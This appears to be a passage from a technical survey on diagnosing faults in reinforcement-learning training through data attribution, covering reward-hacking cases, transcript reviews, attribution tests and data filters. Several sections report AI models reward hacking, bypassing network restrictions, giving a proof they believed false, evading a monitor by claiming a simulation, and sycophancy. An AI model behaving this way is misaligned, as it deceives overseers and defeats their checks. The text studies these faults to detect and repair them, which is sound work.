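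The result of 26 out of 29 is less impressive than it looks because of how the researchers chose the excerpts. If a hypothesis predicted that a habit would increase, they picked a late excerpt that showed the habit and a random early one. Suppose royal titles appeared in 5 per cent of excerpts throughout training. A judge told that the titles became more common would still be right 97.5 per cent of the time by choosing the excerpt with the titles. Passing the test therefore shows that the judge can recognise the habit, but the evidence that the habit became more common has to come from the correlations and keyword counts.

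Drawing both excerpts at random lowered the average gain only from 8 to 7 percentage points for single features and left it at 8.3 for summaries. The paper gives no such figure for the grouped features, whose best examples gained 44 to 53 points. The counts of 9 and 3 are also uncertain, because every single-feature and summary example that the paper lists has a p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05.

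Without a hypothesis, the volunteers were right 48 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. A hypothesis about claiming spheres of influence raised their accuracy to 100 per cent, and one about imperial role-play raised it to 83 per cent. But a hypothesis about foreign languages lowered it to 20 per cent, and several of its pairs contained no foreign text. On average, the grouped features raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points and the summaries lowered it by about 16.

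These figures are based on very few answers. The study collected 277 answers for 18 hypotheses, but about half were given without a hypothesis, which leaves roughly eight per hypothesis. With eight answers, chance alone often moves the result by 18 points.

Three of the hypotheses predicted that something would decrease, and volunteers who saw them were right at most 25 per cent of the time. They may have chosen the excerpt that showed the behaviour as the later one, when it was the earlier. An engineer who gives reviewers a hypothesis like this should spell out which excerpt it implies is later. Short excerpts also put the summaries at a disadvantage, since nobody can judge from 250 tokens whether an agent has become more deceptive.

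Yan and colleagues also tested the hypotheses as advice by adding ten of the behaviours, with examples, to the instructions of an untrained model playing France. Its average score rose 14 per cent, from 38.2 to 43.7. They report ten games with the advice and ten without, but their test statistic of 2.91 matches 20 games of each. With ten, the same averages and spreads give about 2.06, which is just short of significance. They did not try other advice of the same length, so the gain may not depend on these particular behaviours.

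### Two faults in the Diplomacy runs

The failing run had a simple fault, but its rewards stayed close to the other run's until step 9. At each step, Yan and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 SAE features to tell which run a rollout came from. Given one random rollout from each run, the classifier could tell which was which more than 80 per cent of the time by step 6, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and almost every time after step 9.

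Most of this came from a single feature, which was active when the agent correctly used the tool that ends a phase. Its activity changed sharply from step 6 in the successful run but stayed flat in the failing run, where the agent had never learned to use the tool.

An engineer watching this feature would have had three steps' warning, but Yan and colleagues chose the features after they knew which run had failed. Two healthy runs can also come to differ in style, so a difference doesn't prove that one is faulty. Before setting an alarm threshold, an engineer would need to measure how much several healthy runs normally differ. Counting successful calls to each tool would have revealed this fault without an SAE, but someone would have had to think of counting them first.

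The other case came from the successful run. The SAE showed that the agent increasingly sent duplicate messages, unsurprisingly, since 50 messages earned as much reward as capturing a supply centre. Researchers reading those rollouts noticed that the agent had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Simple text searches confirmed that both kinds of duplication increased late in training.

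Yan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task) that spread to a similar but unrewarded action. Training may instead have reinforced the diary habit directly, because GRPO gives the whole rollout one advantage and so strengthens everything the agent wrote in a high-scoring game. If games with many duplicate messages also happened to contain duplicate diary entries, training would have reinforced both. Frequency counts can't separate these explanations, but comparing diary entries within each group of 16 rollouts would help, because the second explanation requires games with more duplicate entries to have scored higher. In either case, an engineer who found only the diary habit would see no reward for it and might look for the cause in the wrong place.

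### Tracing OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread through several generations of its models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases did not seem alarming, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

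Splitting the responses by personality gave the first useful clue. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Responses with this personality made up 2.5 per cent of the total but contained 66.7 per cent of "goblin" mentions. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response. If the model had only been copying an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

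OpenAI then audited the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. Comparing answers to the same task matters because some tasks earn higher rewards whatever words the model uses. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets, it tended to score outputs with either word higher.

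That percentage gives the direction of the difference but not its size. It also doesn't show that the word itself raised the reward, because answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. Replacing the goblin in each answer with something duller and scoring it again would show how much of the extra reward came from the word. The cause hardly matters for the spread of the habit, since training makes the model more likely to use whatever words the rewarded answers contain.

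The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it did not explain why goblins also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions with and without the instructions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in each case. The habit had apparently spread from responses with the instructions to responses without them, much as the duplicates may have spread from messages to the diary.

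OpenAI then reused some of the model's rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause and removed the reward.

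This evidence fits together well, but OpenAI does not report training a model without the goblin examples, so we don't know how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from them. Gradient attribution could in principle rank the examples by their estimated influence, though its scores would need checking too.

Inspecting the model alone would have revealed part of this. An engineer could have asked GPT-5.4 the same questions with and without the Nerdy instructions and found that the instructions made it far more likely to mention goblins. Feature attribution might have highlighted the word "playful", and an SAE trained on the model might have had a feature for whimsical creatures. But none of these methods would have shown that a particular reward favoured goblins, because the reward is not part of the trained model. With GPT-5.5, the engineer would have found the habit without any Nerdy instructions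 to explain it. Tracing it back required the old rewards and a record of which rollouts OpenAI had reused. A debugging log for a language model should therefore record each rollout's score and where it goes after training.

### Anthropic's reviews of training transcripts

Some faults are much rarer than goblins. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across the reinforcement-learning run for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's 2026 system card (a report published with a new model). Another Claude model summarised the transcripts in stages and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Researchers read the results throughout training.

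The most notable finding was that the model sometimes bypassed network restrictions to download data that gave it a shortcut. It tried this in about 0.05 per cent of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 per cent. Someone reading 1,000 random transcripts would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a success, while a sample of 300,000 should contain about 30 successes.

A model's words can also point to a broken task. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes a review of reinforcement-learning behaviour. In one example, which Taucher (2025) quotes in the forum thread *System card*, the model concluded in its private notes that a theorem could not be proved, then gave a reasonable-looking proof anyway. A reviewer who read only the answer could have missed both the deception and the impossible task.

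According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company noticed through such reviews in February 2026 that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned one. The habit had spread from environments whose instructions did mention a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, which discarded three days of training, and changed the environments.

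By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Anthropic does not say how many had each problem, so the figure is not a rate of reward hacking.

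Anthropic reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. This can easily happen when cheating is rare. Suppose 50 of 100,000 transcripts contain a certain kind of cheating, and an automated reader flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 45 transcripts with cheating and about 1,000 without, so a reviewer who dismissed every warning would be right about 96 per cent of the time. Grouping warnings by environment would help, because a broken task tends to produce many of them.

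An engineer has to measure the automated reader's error rates on transcripts that people have labelled. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built the MALT dataset for this purpose after using such readers without a reliable way to check them. The dataset contains natural and deliberately prompted examples of reward hacking and of models hiding their abilities, along with ordinary transcripts for measuring false alarms.

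The text can also mislead the model that reads it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined tests in which Claude models attacked real computer systems while supposedly working in a simulation. In the most serious case, an automated monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model repeatedly claimed in its written reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50 per cent. In the theorem example, however, the reasoning revealed what the model was doing. It therefore makes sense to run an automated reader with and without the reasoning, and to look closely at transcripts where the results differ.

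A transcript may also lack information an engineer needs. Anthropic found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its thinking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues, in an openly speculative appendix, that a much simpler check, reading 100 random samples of the exact text the reward function received, would probably have caught the error. About 8 per cent of environments had the bug, and if 8 per cent of samples came from them, the chance of missing it in all 100 would be about one in 4,000. A small random sample is enough to find a fault this common, provided the reviewer reads the text the grader received and knows what it should not contain.

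Even a large review may not find a cause. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched its training episodes for the kind of reasoning that the models had used to excuse their actions. An automated classifier flagged milder forms of it in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of episodes across five models. In the largest group of these, the model had decided that the tests would not check for a violation. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's episodes, the model reasoned that a harmful action was acceptable because it was in a simulation. These episodes came mostly from a set of computer-use tasks, some of which were faulty in ways that made the intended solution unavailable.

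Those tasks were a plausible cause, and Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of them. But the excuses became less common as Mythos 5 trained, which would be surprising if the rewards encouraged them. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause and was unsure how closely the mild cases in training were related to the severe one.

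## Testing whether an attribution is right

Every attribution method ranks some samples first, and a reader can usually think of a reason why they belong there, so a plausible ranking is weak evidence that the attribution is right. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a language model that picked up the habit of telling distressed users that their feelings were valid. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of its 25,000 training examples contained such wording, and those 50 or so examples looked like the likely source. But when the researchers removed the 10 per cent of examples that attribution methods ranked as most responsible, the retrained model used the phrase as often as before.

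Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) say in *TRAK* that reading the top-ranked samples is a useful sanity check but is often subjective and unreliable. For example, two photographs can look alike even if one has little influence on how a network classifies the other.

### Five tests

An engineer can test a method more rigorously in five steps:

1. Plant a known cause, by training in a behaviour through chosen samples, so that there is a right answer to find.
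2. Remove the samples that the method names, retrain, and measure the behaviour again.
3. Remove the same number of random samples and retrain, as a control.
4. Compare the method with trivial ones, such as a keyword search.
5. Repeat the whole test with several random seeds.

Rosser and Lee deliberately introduced a cause of misalignment by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 18.7 per cent of test questions. They then removed 6,000 examples and retrained, choosing the examples by a different method each time.

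| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC, a gradient method | 71% | 12.2% |
| Comparing the model's activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| A probe (a simple classifier of activations) | 76% | 2.7% |
| A language model that read each example | 97% | 0.0% |

The random control shows that most of the gradient method's effect had nothing to do with the attribution. Removing the examples the gradient method picked cut misalignment by a third, but removing random examples cut it by a quarter. The gradient method also found slightly more of the risky examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, so testing an attribution requires retraining as well as counting the risky examples it finds.

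The best method here was to have a language model read the data, which works well when the cause is visible in the text. Keyword search can also be a strong baseline. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) included BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, in its retraining test. Removing the samples chosen by the paper's own method did more damage than removing those chosen by BM25, but the test covered only four generated texts.

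Repeating the test matters because influence scores for the same data can change with the random seed, as *f-INE* (2025) found. It also takes a lot of compute. To measure the effects of removing single examples from a set of just 1,024, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 seeds. For each seed, it trained one small language model on all the data and 50 more that each lacked one example, for 2,550 runs in total. Runs with the same seed shared their starting weights and data order, so less of the difference between them was noise. Sharing a seed helps less in online reinforcement learning, because an agent whose policy has changed soon collects different data.

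### The linear datamodeling score

Removing the top-ranked samples tests only the top of the list. Park and colleagues designed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to test the scores as a whole. The engineer draws m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training data, all the same size, and retrains on each. If τᵢ is the method's score for sample i, its prediction for a subset is the sum

g(S) = Σ τᵢ, over the samples i in S

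and the LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measured results f(S):

LDS = ρ( [g(S₁), …, g(Sₘ)], [f(S₁), …, f(Sₘ)] )

Suppose samples A, B, C and D have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1.

| Subset | Predicted result | Measured probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0.9 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.7 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.8 |
| C and D | −1 | 0.2 |

The method ranks the subsets correctly except for swapping the middle two, which gives an LDS of 0.8. A real test needs far more subsets, and Park and colleagues suggest training 100 to 500 models. *RL-IF* reported correlations of this type of about 0.2 for two simulated robots.

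A low LDS can come from noisy retraining as well as from a poor method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that averaging R training runs per subset gives

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

where λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets. (The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves almost identically.) For a small image classifier, λ was 3.43. A method with a true correlation of 0.5 would then score 0.24 with one run per subset, 0.39 with five and 0.46 with twenty. Using more subsets does not correct this bias.

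The remedy is to train at least twice on each subset, estimate the noise from the differences between the runs, and subtract it. With two runs per subset, Vary and colleagues could reproduce the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

The LDS also assumes that the effects of samples add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that individual scores don't retain all the joint effects of training data. If either of two rollouts is enough to teach a habit, removing one changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the habit. No pair of scores, added together, can correctly predict the result for every combination of the two rollouts.

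### BehaviorTrace

BehaviorTrace, which Nautiyal released in October 2026, applies most of these tests to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO. The planted behaviour was to answer any prompt containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT".

The model would almost never write QZXBT by chance, so Nautiyal first fine-tuned it on ten examples. GRPO training then ran for 1,000 steps, each with four groups of four answers. During the first 200 steps, about half the answers were eligible for a bonus reward of 8 if they contained QZXBT. The answers that received the bonus were the known cause of the behaviour, which Nautiyal measured as the share of 20 new frobnitz prompts for which the model wrote the word.

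To check that the bonus caused the behaviour, Nautiyal removed the boosted rollouts and retrained. The share of prompts for which the model gave the word fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts at random changed nothing on any seed. With 20 prompts, these drops are only seven, three and six prompts, so their sizes are rough, but the contrast with random removal is convincing. On the first seed, the retrained model still gave the word for about 65 per cent of prompts, because the ten fine-tuning examples had already taught it part of the behaviour.

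This check was done in an earlier set-up that closely matched the main one, except that the bonus stayed on throughout training. Those runs were also done before Nautiyal began using the tests that caught faulty runs, including one that had silently resumed from an old checkpoint. The main experiment therefore relies on a cause that Nautiyal verified only in a similar experiment.

### Gradient size and GRPO's normalisation

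Nautiyal had each method rank all the rollouts, then scored it by how many of the top ones were boosted. If 1,500 rollouts were boosted, the score was the share of the top 1,500 that were boosted. The targeted methods compared each rollout's gradient with the gradient for producing QZXBT. A control ranked the rollouts by gradient size, without any information about the behaviour.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
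|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the QZXBT gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Simplified version of TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The control, which used gradient size alone, did about as well as the targeted methods and beat all of them on two of the three seeds. Without it, the targeted methods would have looked successful, because they all did more than four times as well as chance.

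GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which cancels out the size of the bonus. If one answer in a group of four gets a bonus of 8 and the others get nothing, its advantage is 1.73 and theirs are −0.58. A bonus of 1 would give the same advantages.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that when each answer's reward is either 0 or 1, a group's update is

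g = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here k of the G answers are right, and s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average log-probability gradients of the right and wrong answers. In a group of four, σ is 0.43 with one right answer, 0.5 with two, and 0 when all are right or all are wrong. The size of a step's gradient therefore depends heavily on how many of its groups had mixed rewards.

The planted bonus produced those mixed rewards. Even if all four answers in a group contained QZXBT, each had a 50% chance of being eligible for the bonus, so about seven in eight such groups would still have had mixed rewards. Ranking by gradient size therefore picked out the steps in which the bonus was active.

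The experiment's design also made it hard for the targeted methods to do better. It saved only one gradient per step, so all 16 rollouts in a step got the same score, and no method could rank a boosted rollout above the others in its step. In the early steps, 43 to 47 per cent of rollouts were boosted, and every method, including random ranking, scored within about 0.03 of that share. Ranking the first 200 steps at the top would have scored 0.43 to 0.47, higher than any of the attribution methods.

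### Fluency and unstable results

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each answer. The logs lacked the original text, so this test used new answers from a checkpoint at step 100. The score was the probability that a method ranked an answer containing QZXBT above an answer from the same group without it, so random ranking would score 0.5.

This time the misleading signal was fluency, the average log-probability the model gives to the words of an answer. On one set of answers from seed 2, fluency scored 0.724, while the two targeted gradient methods scored 0.669 and 0.652. Fluency did at least as well as the gradient methods at all three checkpoints.

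By step 100, between 82 and 93 per cent of answers contained QZXBT, so an answer without it was unusual for the model. If the model writes QZXBT at a given position with probability 0.9, the log-probability there is −0.1 for an answer that has it and −2.3 or lower for one that does not. Any score that tracks how typical an answer is will therefore separate answers with QZXBT from those without it, whatever caused the habit. As expected, fluency was least informative on seed 2, where the smallest share of answers contained QZXBT.

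After Nautiyal adjusted for fluency, the results depended on the seed:

| Score after adjusting for fluency | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Nautiyal had decided in advance that direction would have to beat both chance and gradient size, with a sufficiently narrow margin of error. Direction beat chance on two seeds and beat gradient size on two, but not the same two, and no seed met the full standard.

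The second set of answers from seed 1's checkpoint gave a score of 0.526, which is outside the first set's 95 per cent interval of 0.548 to 0.700. That interval came from resampling one set of answers, so it did not include the variation between sets or between training runs. The training runs used identical settings, yet their final models gave the word for 100, 40 and 70 per cent of the test prompts.

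### A signal in the trigger word itself

One result held on all three seeds. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone with two targets, and it was closer to the one built from places where the word occurred in real answers than to an artificial one that put the word at the start of a reply. The cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 for the first target and −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11 for the second.

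The word is only a few tokens of a long answer, so the rest of the answer outweighs its gradient. Scoring short passages instead of whole rollouts might avoid this. But the result shows only that one word's gradients are similar across different real answers. A text search would also find the word. Nautiyal describes the finding as a lead rather than a tested method.

The paper ends with a checklist for anyone who evaluates attribution in reinforcement learning:

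- Rank the samples by gradient size alone, and require the method to beat that ranking.
- Work out the chance score and the best possible score before setting a pass mark.
- Check that the saved gradients cover the parameters involved in the behaviour. An earlier version of BehaviorTrace saved only the first 65,536 parameters, which covered about 43 vocabulary entries and missed the trigger word.
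- Build the target from real answers that show the behaviour.
- Compare the method with fluency, and adjust for fluency.
- Use several training seeds and several sets of answers.

A test with one small model and one planted word can show that these errors can happen, but not how common they are. The effect of GRPO's normalisation should carry over to larger models, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on model size. How misleading the effect is will depend on whether the samples that caused the behaviour also made rewards vary. The effect may not apply to PPO, which doesn't group samples as GRPO does. The fluency problem should be worst for habits that appear in nearly every answer.

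The failure to identify individual rollouts is harder to generalise, because Nautiyal tested only one type of gradient method with the fluency adjustment, at one training step, and on regenerated answers. The boosted rollouts were also unusually easy to find without attribution, since searching the highly rewarded answers for the planted word finds nearly the same set. Attribution would be more useful when a behaviour's cause doesn't resemble the behaviour, but BehaviorTrace did not test such a case.

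### Probe-based data attribution

Some newer methods compare activations instead of gradients. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies a fault that OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, developed during direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused when they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

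1. For each of 150 such requests, take the answers that the model gives before and after DPO. Run both through the earlier model, average the activations over each answer, and subtract the "before" average from the "after" one. The mean of these differences is the behaviour vector.
2. For each training pair, subtract the rejected answer's average activations from the chosen answer's in the same way.
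3. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their vector and the behaviour vector.

In the pairs the probe ranked highest, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Goodfire removed the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retrained the model, which reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 per cent. Removing pairs at random, or selecting them with a gradient method or a language model that rated toxicity, reduced it less, though the last two methods did better than the probe when Goodfire removed the fewest pairs. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the top pairs reduced the behaviour by 78 per cent. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the language model.

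The probe and gradient scores provide related evidence. *Concept Influence* (2026) shows mathematically that simple probe methods approximate influence functions, a family of gradient-based methods, when the target is a concept instead of a single test example. The probe's ranking needs the same retraining tests as rankings from gradient scores.

### Behaviours with no small set of causes

The same approach failed on sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that the rate of this behaviour in OLMo-3-7B rose from 12 to 32 per cent during DPO. They ranked the roughly 260,000 training pairs with a probe and removed up to 60,000 of them, but the rate did not fall.

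Nothing in the data resembled the behaviour. Only 11 conversations contained a user correcting a fact, and the model did not give up a correct answer in any of them. The chosen answers agreed with the user's views slightly less often than the rejected ones did.

The cause was the difference between the models that wrote the answers. In half the dataset, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. DPO pushes the student towards the large model and away from the small one, so each pair apparently makes the student slightly more sycophantic, even if the answers are about something else. Training on these prompts gave a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6 per cent. Across 15 students trained with different pairs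 of writers, the log ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the students' rates.

A random 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so an engineer could remove over 70 per cent of the data without reducing the effect. No list of 60,000 pairs blamed for the effect could have passed the removal test, however good the attribution method. Blank and colleagues did not repeat Goodfire's procedure exactly, because their formula takes the "after" activations from the later model, but that would not explain why random subsets worked so well.

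If removing the identified samples has no effect, either the method identified the wrong samples or the remaining data is enough to teach the behaviour. Training on random subsets of different sizes helps distinguish these cases. Another test is training on only the identified samples and comparing the result with training on a random set of the same size. Blank and colleagues ran this test on 25,000 pairs that a second method had selected as especially sycophantic. With the usual training settings, these pairs produced no more sycophancy than 25,000 random pairs.

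Rosser and Lee's results suggest that such behaviours are common in supervised fine-tuning. The methods that had found the planted financial advice mostly did no better than random removal on natural habits, such as presenting both sides of an argument. Refusing harmful requests was the main exception. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits, perhaps because the model had learned them earlier and any fine-tuning as an assistant brought them out. The runs were small, using 1 per cent of the original dataset, but they show that a method can pass a planted test and still fail on a natural behaviour.

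Replacing training data can reveal causes that removing it misses. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers fine-tuned a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts with answers from another Gemini model. The fine-tuned model learned to doubt that the year was 2026. The answers to 734 of the prompts mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect, but keeping them and replacing their answers with ones from non-Gemini models removed the doubt. One possible reason is that the remaining Gemini answers contained milder signs of the same doubt, which were enough to teach it when nothing contradicted them.

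All these examples of diffuse causes come from fixed datasets, so they don't show how often online reinforcement learning produces them. Online training could easily produce them, since a reward that slightly favours a trait in every group would spread the cause over the whole run. An engineer could test for this by changing the reward and retraining from the same checkpoint, without having to identify which rollouts were responsible.

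## Choosing a repair and checking that it worked

A correct attribution identifies the records a behaviour depends on, but the right repair depends on what is wrong with those records. Deleting them is the wrong repair for most kinds of fault, even though it is the easiest.

### Matching the repair to the fault

| Fault | Repair | Effect of deleting the records instead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | Correct the reward code and any stored rewards, then retrain | In log A, none: the value of going right stays at 0 |
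| Falls logged as time limits | Correct the flags | The agent loses the evidence of what happens when it falls |
| Missing experience | Make the agent try the neglected actions | The gap gets wider |
| Wrong advantages | Improve the value estimates | The same value network produces new errors in the next round |
| Wrong buffer size or uneven sampling | Change the size or the sampling rule | The agent loses correct records |
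| Bug in the training code | Fix the code and retrain | The bug remains |
| Network damaged by earlier training | Return to an earlier checkpoint or reset the network | The damage stays in the weights |
| A few corrupted records that nobody can correct | Delete them | This is the right repair |

An engineer can often correct records directly in a replay buffer or offline log. If the reward comes from a formula, a short program can recompute it for every stored step, and further updates will move the action values towards the corrected targets. With PPO or GRPO, the faulty rollouts are usually gone and only their effect on the weights remains. The engineer then has to correct the reward and return to a checkpoint from before the fault, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Rolling back an off-policy agent also requires restoring or correcting its buffer, because training on the faulty records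 again would reintroduce the fault.

To correct a wrong advantage, the engineer needs a better estimate of the return. In a simulator, the engineer can get one by repeatedly restoring the recorded state, taking the recorded action and letting the current policy continue, then averaging the returns. If single returns have a standard deviation of 10, the average of 25 runs has a standard error of 2. Hu and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding to do for every record in a complex environment. But checking a few dozen suspect records may be enough to show whether the value network's estimates are consistently too high or too low and the network needs more training.

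When deletion is the right repair in PPO, the engineer should cut the episode off before the corrupted step, mark it as truncated, and only then compute the advantages. An advantage includes rewards from later in the episode, so if the advantages are computed first, one corrupted reward also distorts those of the steps before it.

### Filtering every round with IIF

Some methods delete records automatically throughout training, without a diagnosis. Hu and colleagues built Iterative Influence-Based Filtering (IIF) by adding a scoring step to each round of PPO:

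1. Collect a rollout buffer with the current policy.
2. Score each record by its effect on the return target, using gradients from the start of the round.
3. Discard the worst p per cent of the records with negative scores.
4. Run PPO's usual updates on the remaining records, and begin the next round with the new policy.

On six game and robot tasks, IIF needed 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds than standard PPO to reach the same performance. It reached PPO's best return in 29 to 72 per cent less running time. Discarding a similar number of random records gave worse results than standard PPO, so the gain did not come simply from training on less data. Hu and colleagues also tried favouring records with large TD errors, as prioritised replay does. This nearly matched IIF on FrozenLake but learned more slowly than standard PPO on LunarLander.

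The next table shows how the average saving in rounds depended on p.

| Share of negative records dropped | FrozenLake | Acrobot | MiniGrid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 23.5% | 29.2% | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| 25% | 30.5% | 35.1% | 60.3% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 33.7% | 36.7% | 67.0% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 32.7% | 35.0% | 75.4% | 8.9% |

Dropping every negative record was often worse than dropping only some. It saved the most rounds on MiniGrid, but Hu and colleagues report that in general it made training less stable and lowered the final return. This is probably because each score estimates the effect of removing only that record. Suppose a parameter should rise by 1, and two records each raise it by 1. Removing either record corrects the overshoot, so both look harmful, but removing both leaves the parameter unchanged.

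The headline savings come from the best p for each task, chosen after trying several values. An engineer who had to guess p would save less, especially on a task like LunarLander.

Hu and colleagues also used IIF to make GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, less toxic. In each round the model continued 256 prompts, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. IIF dropped about half of the continuations, which cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds. It also converged in about half as many rounds, so the total running time fell by a factor of about four, and it reached a higher reward than standard PPO. It matched PPO's reward in about a sixth of PPO's time.

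This result depended on the attribution target. With the return target from the game tasks, IIF improved quickly at first but ended with the same performance as PPO. The successful target multiplied the log-probability of the whole answer by the advantage at its last token, the token that receives the classifier's score.

### Filtering across rounds with RINSE

IIF judges a record only by its effect within one round, whereas RINSE, the filter proposed in *RL-IF*, looks several rounds ahead:

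1. Train with ordinary PPO for up to five rounds, saving the data and the updates. Stop early if the average return falls.
2. Score every record in this window by its effect on the policy at the end of the window, ignoring the sampling effect.
3. Discard the worst of the negative records, typically a tenth of them.
4. Go back to the policy from the start of the window and train it again on the remaining records, with a penalty that limits how far it can drift.
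5. Start the next window from the resulting policy.

On six tasks, RINSE needed 42.8 per cent fewer rollouts on average than standard PPO to reach the same performance. But scoring the records and training twice added between 62 and 128 per cent to the time per round. RINSE took 64 per cent of PPO's total time on HalfCheetah, but 103 per cent on Ant and 116 per cent on FrozenLake. It is therefore most useful when collecting data is the slowest part of training, as with a physical robot.

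The scores may not account for all of RINSE's gains. RINSE raised the best return on Ant from 734 to 1,643 and on BipedalWalker from 48 to 146. When the researchers replaced the early-stopping rule with a fixed window, training on those two tasks became slow and erratic, so much of the gain depended on the stopping rule. Heavy filtering was risky here too, since dropping half or all of the negative records on HalfCheetah gave a lower final return than no filtering.

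RINSE also reduced toxicity in GPT-Neo more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as IIF. The comparison is somewhat unfair to IIF, because both filters used a discard setting of 10 per cent, whereas in Hu and colleagues' own experiment much of IIF's time saving came from dropping about half of the data.

### Filters for language-model reasoning

Other groups have adapted influence scores to models that solve problems step by step. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) compares the gradient of each PPO rollout with the gradient for imitating a set of worked solutions that people prefer. Its method, I-PPO, drops rollouts with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores.

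I-PPO was tested on five models with one to eight billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA-3-8B answered 68.3 per cent correctly when trained with I-PPO and 55.7 per cent when trained with PPO. Discarding a random half of the rollouts did worse than I-PPO. However, I-PPO also learns indirectly from the worked solutions, which ordinary PPO does not use. A fairer comparison would give PPO the same solutions as extra training examples.

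The filter did find a weakness in the reward, which depended only on the final answer. Among rollouts with correct answers, those with negative scores more often contained faulty logic, nonsense or skipped steps. GPT-4o assigned these labels, which matched human judgement in 93 of 100 checked cases. Some rollouts with positive scores had the same problems, so filtering reduced the bad reasoning that earned reward but did not eliminate it.

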